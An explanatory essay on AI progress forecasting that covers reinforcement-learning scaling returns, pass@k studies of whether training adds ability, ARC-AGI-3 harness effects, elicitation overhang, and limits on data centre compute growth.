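In October 2025 Ord compared the slopes of the two o1 charts. The line for reinforcement learning was about half as steep as the line for inference, so the same gain took twice as many tenfold increases. If multiplying inference compute by I gives some improvement, then multiplying reinforcement learning compute by R gives the same improvement when

R = I²

A 10-fold increase in reinforcement learning therefore improves performance about as much as a 3-fold increase in inference compute, since √10 is about 3.2. Matching a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes a 10,000-fold (100²) increase in reinforcement learning. On AIME, either would raise a model's score from about 20% to 80%.

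The figure of 10,000 is rounded up and slightly pessimistic. A rise from 33% to 66% over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step, and at that rate going from 20% to 80% would take a factor of about 4,300. The o3 chart gives 15.5 points per step and a factor of about 7,400. Two other comparisons fit the rule. Ord believes that o3 had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3. GPT-5's threefold advantage over o3 would fit a further tenfold increase, but OpenAI hasn't said how much reinforcement learning GPT-5 had, so this comparison is weak support.

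Ord also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates equated a 100-fold increase in training compute with a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute, which by his rule would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He calculates that for xAI's Grok 4, this would mean replacing every chip in its data centre with five more data centres of the same size and using five years of the world's electricity. The million-fold figure combines two rough conversions, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Using the slopes directly from the o1 charts gives a figure closer to 300,000, which is still far from feasible.

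Despite these poor returns, reinforcement learning improved models in 2024 and 2025 with little extra compute, because it started as a tiny share of the total. The table extends Ord's example, in which o1's reinforcement learning used about 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Each row has ten times as much reinforcement learning as the one above, which by his rule is worth the same threefold increase in thinking time.

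| Reinforcement learning compute, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Growth in the total from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

The early increase in reinforcement learning from 1% to 10% of pretraining spending added only 9% to the total cost of training. Once spending on the two is equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten. A chart that xAI showed at Grok 4's launch in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached the point of equal spending.

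### Whether the training adds ability or surfaces it

Ord's estimates concern the resources needed for progress by this route. Another dispute is over whether that progress has a limit. If reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do, the base model's abilities limit how much the training can achieve.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning, and gave both many attempts at each problem. They worked with open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They counted a problem as solved if any of k attempts was correct, a measure known as pass@k. For a problem that a model solves with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success is

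pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The trained models solved far more problems than the base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256).

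An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model that solves each problem 5% of the time averages 5% on one attempt but almost certainly solves both within 256 attempts. If training raises its success rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, its one-attempt average rises to 45%, but it can't solve the other problem however many attempts it gets.

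Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 questions, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They also found that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two competition problems. They conclude that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, expanded the range of problems the model could solve, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to distill from.

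Chen, Zheng and colleagues challenged this conclusion in June 2026 in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) They note that a model that solves a problem once in eight attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can make it fail on other problems. A decline in the total could therefore hide real gains.

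They found such gains in a 7-billion-parameter model. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Much of the loss came from training for too long. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, the average single-attempt score on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks.

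This shows that the decline isn't inevitable, but it is weaker evidence that training creates new abilities. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the "unsolvable" problems. Chen and colleagues also tested a method that concentrates training on unsolved problems. With this method, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3% to 63.3%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. On the other three benchmarks, the gain over the base model was at most 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of short training runs to the model putting its answer in the expected format.

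*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) offers another explanation for the earlier results, with the hypothesis that reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model when the model has already studied worked solutions to the same questions. In its experiments, reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. The hypothesis can't fully explain what Yue and colleagues found, because in mathematics they too compared models that had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Thirty-two attempts may also be too few to reveal the pattern they found, since their base models sometimes overtook the trained ones only after hundreds of attempts.

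*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) favours the view that further training draws out abilities the base model already had. It concludes that reinforcement learning changes the distribution of a model's final outputs without reshaping how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. Arithmetic errors are only a narrow test of that view.

Whether the ability is new may matter little for forecasting. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length, so better performance on individual steps can make whole problems solvable. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and any error makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed about once in 38,000 attempts, so if it tries 256 times, all of its attempts will almost always fail. If training raises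 its reliability to 99% per step, it will succeed 37% of the time without having learned any new kind of step. These numbers are only illustrative, because real errors can sometimes be corrected and often occur together. Still, a developer could get a very dangerous system by making familiar steps extremely reliable.

Yue and colleagues also provide some evidence that developers have a lot left to draw out of base models. With each of six training algorithms, the trained model's single-attempt score remained more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. This gap is a measured overhang, at least on problems where a program can identify the correct answer among the 256 attempts.

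### What post-training achieves at a fixed level of pretraining

The experiments on 7-billion-parameter models may not carry over to larger models or better methods. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, using scores from thousands of open models. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceeded, then checks whether newer models exceeded it.

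On four of six benchmarks, the best scores at a given amount of pretraining compute mostly did not keep rising. The big exception was MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 over the period, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge across many subjects. Larger models also kept their advantage on MMLU-Pro. Newer models of that size have often had more pretraining as well, so post-training can't account for the whole rise.

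This fits the idea that post-training is much better at improving reasoning than at adding knowledge. A model can work out a proof by thinking longer, but it can't work out the boiling point of an obscure compound it has never read about. Among the newly tested models, mathematics scores also improved mainly in those with the most pretraining compute, so better post-training did not make up for a weak base. However, the comparison may understate what long reasoning can do. Scores on graduate-level science questions were among the stable ones, but OpenAI's models improved on such questions when they thought longer.

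### Ord's slowdown and the results since

In October 2025, Ord thought that one more tenfold increase in reinforcement learning might bring another jump beyond GPT-5, but that the easy gains would then be over. He also thought that pretraining had stalled, so he expected compute to bring less progress than many people assumed. That left inference scaling, which gives a model more time without making it more intelligent.

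Reinforcement learning did come to require a lot of compute, as the later stages of training caught up with pretraining. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), the data company Scale AI says reinforcement learning makes up more than half of its training work, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Scale AI sells this kind of work, and its share of projects isn't a share of compute, but the shift toward reinforcement learning is clear enough.

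Benchmarks have so far not shown the marked slowdown in 2026 that someone might have predicted from Ord's argument. Epoch's index kept rising at its previous pace, and METR's time horizons continued to lengthen.

His exchange rate may still be right. He had assumed that pretraining would stay stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall steeply in 2026, and a better base model raises the success rate from which reinforcement learning starts. His rule also describes the methods behind o1 and o3. If a new method gets the same result from a tenth of the compute, it provides the next tenfold increase in effective training without extra compute. Testing the rule properly would require plotting scores against reinforcement learning compute for a single recent base model, and the leading companies mostly keep such curves confidential.

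### What superintelligence from a fixed base model would take

Even if pretraining stopped tomorrow, the evidence doesn't rule out developers reaching superhuman performance by further training the base models they already have. In Go, reinforcement learning took systems beyond the best human players. But a Go program that plays against itself faces an opponent of equal strength, so it wins about half its games, and each result carries close to the most information a win or loss can. When a language model attempts a problem far beyond its ability, it fails every time, so the results give it nothing to learn from.

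Developers would therefore need a vast supply of tasks at the edge of the model's ability. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh says the companies are betting that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skills. He thinks developers must also be able to repeat each task cheaply, many times and from the same starting point. They can do this with coding, since a thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of the software. But Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents trying to make the same purchase. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but this currently takes a lot of labour. Dwarkesh thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to operate computers than to code.

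The skills would also have to carry over to work that nobody has turned into a training task, including work that has no automatic checks. Chetan Rane of Scale AI told Kantrowitz that some generalisation happens but has "fundamental limitations". If he is right, developers would have to build environments for one occupation after another, and models would still have gaps between the many skills they learned. Scientific research would be especially hard to cover, because an experiment that takes a year provides feedback only once a year.

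A fixed base model would also have to acquire knowledge that its pretraining lacked. Optimists think it could do so within its context window, the text it can work with at one time. Dwarkesh describes their hope that this window could hold the equivalent of an employee's first six months on the job, with no change to the model's parameters. Search tools and better harnesses could also supply some of the missing facts, but a superintelligence would have to understand new fields well enough to advance them.

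The last obstacle is compute. At Ord's rates, a gain equal to that of one GPT generation requires hundreds of thousands of times more reinforcement learning, and superintelligence may be several such gains away. Developers would need far more efficient training methods, or would have to use so much compute for inference that the system could tackle only a few problems at a time. That might be enough if one of those problems were how to pretrain a better model, but then the base model would no longer be fixed.

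## ARC-AGI-3 and the gains from better software around the same model

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters. Developers can also improve the harness, the software around the model, without changing the parameters. This is far cheaper, and outsiders can do it too. If better harnesses help a lot, capability could keep rising well after the last big training run. In 2026, much of the public evidence on this came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, because several groups ran the same models on it with different software.

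### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which also runs the earlier ARC-AGI puzzles, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. The player isn't told the rules or the goal. In one game, rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to arrange the ghosts to hold switches open. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so facts from the internet are of little use.

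Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps another 55 "semi-private" for testing commercial models and 55 fully private for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly use different mechanics, so a score on the public set is not comparable with an official one.

ARC Prize often states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered it for the benchmark only if at least two finished every level. So each game can be solved by some ordinary people, but a typical person would not solve them all. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public set. Successful attempts took a median of eight minutes.

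The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level that a model completes, it is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is roughly the median number among the testers who finished that level. Later levels count for more, and a game's score can't exceed the weighted share of its levels that the model completed. In a five-level game, a model that completes the first three levels at the human pace gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it needs twice as many actions, it gets only 10%. A moderate improvement in play can therefore produce a dramatic improvement in the score.

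### From 0.5% to 62.7% with a minimal harness

For its official results, ARC Prize used a deliberately plain harness, now called the Standard harness. The model gets no tools and carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored 0.4%, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. In July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.2% for that model. GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September.

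The harness stayed much the same over those six months, so most of the rise must have come from the models. Some of the rise may have come from training on similar games. ARC Prize suspects that models were trained on material similar to its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's mapping of numbers to colours although the prompt never mentioned it. ARC Prize released three preview games in July 2025, so developers had more than a year to generate practice games like those in ARC-AGI-3 before Astra came out. The private games were meant to make such practice less useful, but it could still have helped.

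### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

On the day OpenAI launched Astra, ARC Prize published a second set of results for the same model on the same semi-private games. This time it used its Provider Adapter harness, which lets a model use the context management its developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for every setting of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks.

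| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The familiar comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% uses the best result from each column, regardless of effort setting. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points on the maximum setting and 45 on high. The 99.9% run also cost less, at $18,817 (about $340 per game) compared with $26,098 (about $475 per game) for the 62.7% run. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game, before small bonuses.

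OpenAI had explained the likely cause in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its models are trained to reason privately before they act, but the official harness deleted this reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work the game out again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history could hold at most 42 frames, and a game can take hundreds of moves.

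OpenAI changed both settings. It kept the private reasoning from one move to the next, and instead of deleting old messages it used compaction, which summarises the history when it gets too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in showing that its models were better than their scores suggested, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra agree with the explanation.

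The last row of the table suggests that keeping the private reasoning explains only part of the adapter's benefit. With reasoning effort set to none, there should be little private reasoning to keep, but the adapter still raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. Better handling of the long history probably accounts for most of that gain. With the Standard harness, Astra also did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because it then put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness did keep.

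The Standard harness must have left most games unfinished. The public and semi-private games at all six settings make 480 combinations, if ARC Prize ran them all, and both harnesses solved the game in only 167 of them. The adapter's scores were near the maximum throughout, so most of the failures must have come from the Standard harness. A score of 62.7% doesn't show this by itself. Because the score squares efficiency, a model could in principle get 62.7% by finishing every level with 26% more actions than people need.

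### How much of the gap was hidden capability

The Standard score alone badly understated Astra's abilities. But the adapter contains no hints about the games, and OpenAI already used retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so customers had the abilities behind the 99.9% from the start. Most of this gap was therefore not an overhang, because the Standard harness had removed something the model normally works with.

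The harness could not make up for a weaker model either. The same kind of change raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, on easier games. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is already a very large gain.

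The result may also be a poor guide to performance on other work. The benchmark requires exploration over hundreds of moves, so poor memory lowers scores more than it would on most tasks. Its games also have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack. The Next Web reports that Astra only equalled its predecessor on a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which has since rebuilt the index. ARC Prize calls Astra a major advance but does not claim that it is AGI, which ARC Prize defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

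### Harnesses from outside the laboratories

Better evidence of an overhang comes from people who improved on the developers' own agents. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) starts with Claude Code and Codex, commercial coding agents that can already write files and run programs. Its harness adds only a log of every move and the resulting board. The log can grow to 320,000 lines, so instead of reading it all, the model writes short programs that search it, for example for moves that changed the score, or that replay old moves to check a theory of the rules.

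This simple addition raised scores on the public games by 15.7 to 21 percentage points for each of three models. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%. Most of the benefit depended on running code. The model scored 23.1% when it could only read the log, 27.2% with a text search tool, and 38.3% when it could run Python. Fox and colleagues also found gains in NetHack, a dungeon game in which a single attempt can take over 10,000 moves. When GPT-5.6 played five games in a row, its average best result was 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it.

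Four people at a university found these gains in products that two of the richest AI companies had strong reasons to improve. The companies had evidently missed something fairly simple.

Other groups soon reached or nearly reached the maximum score on the public games. NVIDIA reports 100% for Claude Opus 5 with AVO, an agent system it first built to speed up low-level code for its chips. AVO has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects the agent when it gets stuck. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a similar result for the same model with basic tools and PRO-LONG's logging method. Strands Agents has published the code.

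Both reports mention Opus 5's official score of about 30%, but the 70-point difference overstates the effect of the harness. The official figure comes from the harder private games, and NVIDIA also used a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA warns against treating the difference as a measure of AVO's contribution.

ARC Prize's more basic objection to such results is that someone who knows the public games can build their own insights into the harness, and the score then partly measures human intelligence. To show this, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. It also found that an early harness from the Duke University team behind PRO-LONG raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The objection about human insight applies less to PRO-LONG's later version, because its main feature is a plain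 log that would suit any long task, but nobody has published that version's results on the private games.

ARC Prize also predicted in March that the best general ideas from harness research would end up in developers' own products. It gave as a precedent chain-of-thought reasoning, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and later became the basis of o1. If developers adopt good ideas this quickly, an overhang from poor harnesses is unlikely to grow very large while development continues.

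### Combining models and attempts

A developer or customer can also choose among models, or let them try several times. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ten times on every question in 16 benchmarks. Someone who always knew which model was most likely to answer a given question correctly would have made 54% fewer errors, on average, than the best single model on each benchmark.

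That average gives equal weight to benchmarks with hardly any errors left, such as a programming test where a rise from 97.4% to 99.5% counts as an 80% reduction. Average accuracy across the 16 benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%, a 36% reduction in total errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where an agent carries out tasks on a computer's command line, the perfect choice raised the score only from 40.8% to 49.0%.

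The paper's subtitle claims that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, but the figure is again a reduction in errors. Fowler and colleagues got it by also allowing repeated attempts and assuming a judge that always recognises a correct answer and costs nothing. This extends pass@k from one model to many. Suppose that each of 21 models has only a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each try. With ten tries each, the chance of at least one correct answer is 99.998%, so the question counts as solved even though each answer has a 95% chance of being wrong. On a question with four options, ten random guesses include the right answer 94% of the time.

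Fowler and colleagues state these assumptions openly, and the judge is realistic for some work, since a program can run the tests for a piece of code or check a formal proof. Elsewhere, people have to choose a model in advance, which they do poorly. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 automatic methods for sending each question to a suitable model. The best remained 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below a perfect choice, depending on the benchmark, and the leading methods scored almost the same. They had mostly learned which models are good in general, and could not predict which would succeed on a particular question. Ten times more training data, combined with other improvements, added about 1.2 points. Most of the potential that Fowler and colleagues measured is therefore still out of reach for questions without an automatic check.

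*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind staff, collects a wider range of gains that don't come from the base model. These include gains from inference compute, from harnesses, and from assets that the developer lacks, such as a government's classified data. In one example, a new way of combining many attempts let a model with only 4 billion parameters match o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. In another, Google's Big Sleep system for finding security flaws gave a language model a code browser and a debugger and discovered a previously unknown vulnerability.

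Goemans and colleagues think that simple tools add less as models improve, but complex systems add more, because only a strong model can use them well. If so, better base models create new overhangs as the old ones disappear. Their position paper contains no experiments, and they accept that the base model may remain the main constraint.

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that most of the enhancements they surveyed improved benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Those figures are for models that predate reasoning models, and developers have since built many of the same techniques into their products.

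### The dispute over the remaining overhang

Some people who worry about AI risk argue that existing models could do far more if companies stopped replacing them and concentrated on learning to use them. When OpenAI released GPT-3, nobody knew most of what it could do, and people discovered it through years of experiments. By the same reasoning, in three years researchers will know how to get much more out of the models of 2026.

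On this view, developers have hardly tried to get the most out of any one model. They keep a base model for a little under a year and its best post-trained version for only a few months, so they have little reason to perfect the use of a model that a better and cheaper one will soon replace. The tasks they concentrate on also change, from chatbots in 2023 and 2024 to coding agents in 2025 and 2026.

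Thorough elicitation is also hard, because extra inference compute is only a small part of it. Researchers would have to combine better prompts and harnesses with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and activation steering (altering the signals inside a model as it runs), and invent new methods of each kind. Thousands of researchers spent years on ResNet-50, an image model from 2015, and on BERT, a language model from 2018, which may have been the last models to be elicited this thoroughly.

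A bold version of the claim is that a strong team with four years and a tenth of the pretraining compute could get today's models to automate 95% of current AI research tasks. Most people in the field would call that false, but nobody knows how to refute it. This is a good reason not to treat current scores as an upper limit, though it is no reason to believe the claim. If pretraining did stall, many more researchers would turn to elicitation, much as chipmakers turned to multi-core processors when it became hard to make single cores faster.

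Others think the returns are modest. They argue that the overhang has been stable or shrinking since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning has already drawn out the abilities that were easy to reach. Models may still do worse than they could on messy work, but their performance on the tasks they trained for gives a rough idea of how much better they could get. When GPT-5 was new, one sceptic guessed that spending at least as much on inference as on human wages would match 6 to 12 months of ordinary progress, but would be too expensive to be practical. Sceptics also point out that METR worked hard on harnesses for its own tests and gained little compared with waiting six months for the developers' next round of post-training. They add that many failures seem to come from a lack of intelligence that no harness can fix, and that a prompt that solves one task often contains a good deal of human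 thought about that task.

The 2026 results partly support each side. PRO-LONG's improvement on commercial agents shows that useful elicitation can be cheap and still go undone. The sceptics' estimate doesn't cover such gains, because it concerned inference spending. But the gains came on games where memory was the obvious weakness, and the worst of that weakness was in the test's own software. No comparable gains have turned up in ordinary research work, where OpenAI's agents still fail most tasks that would take a person a few hours.

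### Whether an old model can catch up

A fairly direct test of this dispute would be to give a leading model from 12 or 18 months ago the best elicitation now known and see whether it reaches today's level. In late 2026, that model would be GPT-5 or one of the reasoning models from early 2025. No published experiment does quite this.

Fox and colleagues come closest, with a model seven months older than Astra. With PRO-LONG, Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games, a little above the 38.3% that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol got with OpenAI's recommended settings. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Sol had no coding tools. Opus 4.6 was far behind Claude Fable 5, a newer model that scored 82.1% with PRO-LONG and the same limit of 500 moves per game, though that figure takes the better of two attempts at each game. With a higher limit, Fable 5 reached 94.6% on a single attempt.

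NetHack offers a comparison over a shorter period. GPT-5.6's best first game with PRO-LONG scored 25.7%, while the best published result for the newer Astra, with a simple harness and no tools, was 20.6%. The GPT-5.6 figure was the best of ten games and Astra's the best of five, which somewhat favors the older model because it had more chances at a lucky game.

The 4-billion-parameter model that matched o3-mini was about six months newer than o3-mini. Its result shows that a small model can catch up with an older large one, not that better software can improve the same model.

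So far, a better harness seems able to offset a few months of progress for an older model when the newer model has a poor harness, but much of the gap returns when both use the same one. This is only weak evidence for the sceptics, because harnesses are one part of elicitation and nobody also gave the older models new post-training.

A proper test would be to freeze a 2025 model's pretraining, let a good team spend a year improving everything else, including reinforcement learning, and then test the result on private tasks the team had never seen. If the old model then matched the best current one at a similar cost, a large overhang would exist, and capability could rise by at least a year's worth of progress with no new base model. The difficulty argument would then lose much of the support it gets from the cost of pretraining. If the old model improved but the current one gained just as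 much from the same methods, most of the year's progress would have come from the newer model itself, as the sceptics expect. If the old model caught up only at a hundred times the cost, it would be unclear how much the overhang mattered in practice, at least until inference became cheaper. A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because someone might find a better method the year after.

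## The data centre build-out: how long computing power can keep growing

The data centres of 2025 and 2026 are the best test so far of whether shortages of chips, electricity or money will slow pretraining.

### How fast compute has grown

Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Most of this growth comes from spending on training, which rises 3.5-fold a year. The rest comes from better chips, as a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much chip performance each year. The growth rate is less certain for the past two years because companies seldom disclose the size of their training runs. The largest run in Epoch AI's published findings, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 25 times as much as GPT-4 probably used.

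Epoch AI measures data centres in H100 equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The largest site had about 80,000 in August 2024. By November 2026 the largest was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with an estimated 1.5 million. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's computing power has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. The largest site now planned is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million by January 2028, which would slow growth to about 2.2-fold a year. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, since companies may announce other sites or spread one training run across several.

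The world's supply of AI chips has grown more slowly than training runs. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips goes on sale. Broadcom, which competes with Nvidia, doubled the computing power of its shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

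### A growing share of the chips, and longer runs

Training runs cannot outgrow the chip supply indefinitely. They have done so partly because the leading laboratories use a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers had less than half. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If the two companies start from 20% and keep outgrowing the world total at that rate, they will have about 40% of it after two and a half years and over 80% after five. After that, their computing power can grow only slightly faster than the world total.

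Training compute has also grown because runs have become longer. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold each year since 2020 and projects that it will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from 2025 to 2029. A company planning a longer run would probably do better to wait and start with newer chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, annual growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would then exhaust the spare supply sooner.

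### Limits on chips, power and money

The chip industry has some room to shift production towards AI. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) guessed that AI chips took up about 15% of the relevant factory capacity in May 2025, which left room for fewer than three doublings before further growth would depend on new factories. Chips are also improving in ways that operation counts don't measure. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, by an index that includes memory and the links between chips, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. These improvements help more with inference than with larger pretraining runs.

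Electricity for data centres has to be planned well in advance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the world's AI computing at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company internally forecast more than 10 in 2027. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so power can delay a particular project. But Epoch and Redwood cite money and chip production as the reasons compute growth might slow around the end of the decade.

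Money is probably the tightest of these limits. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. In June, Epoch projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, so the companies would have to fund further increases largely from borrowing, reserves or new investors. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in that quarter, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would take it from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion.

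Once the leading laboratories have taken up the spare supply, their compute can grow fourfold a year only if total production does too. With computing power per dollar growing 1.5-fold a year, investment would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch considers growth like this feasible only if AI starts to accelerate the whole economy dramatically.

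### Forecasts of a slowdown

In a forum post, *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov worked out how long such a slowdown could last. GPT-4 trained on about 24,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. Nesov expected OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the much faster Blackwell chips in 2026 and to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. The site would have 160 times the computing power of GPT-4's training system four years earlier, which is 3.55-fold growth a year. At this pace, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he finds borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he thinks nobody will pay unless AI has crossed major capability thresholds by then.

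When budgets stop rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, which he puts at 1.4-fold a year. Training systems would have grown about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. Repeating that would take

t = ln 2000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22.6 years

or until about 2050. Text would run short as well. Nesov calculates that a very sparse model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, would ideally train on about 1,400 trillion tokens in a run of the size possible in 2028. The largest datasets that developers had recently disclosed held about 40 trillion. Repeating good text several times works quite well, but not dozens of times.

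His forecast for 2026 looks accurate so far. Epoch projected that Abilene would reach about a million H100 equivalents in November 2026, which is what 400,000 Blackwell chips provide. A later, more cautious forum estimate puts pretraining runs in 2028 to 2030 at about 900 times GPT-4's compute. On that estimate, another large step would require an AI company with revenue of about a trillion dollars a year, and might still take until the mid-2030s because chip production would have to expand first.

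Readers of Nesov's post suggested that compute would grow faster during the slow period than he projected. One argument was that data centres would become 30% to 60% cheaper if Nvidia's profit margins shrank. Nesov replied that even a 60% saving would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another reader based an estimate on chip supply. AI then used only 5% to 10% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chipmaker, and was taking up spare capacity as fast as the supply of memory and packaging allowed. This reader expected compute to grow 1.56-fold a year in the long run. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would still take 17 years.

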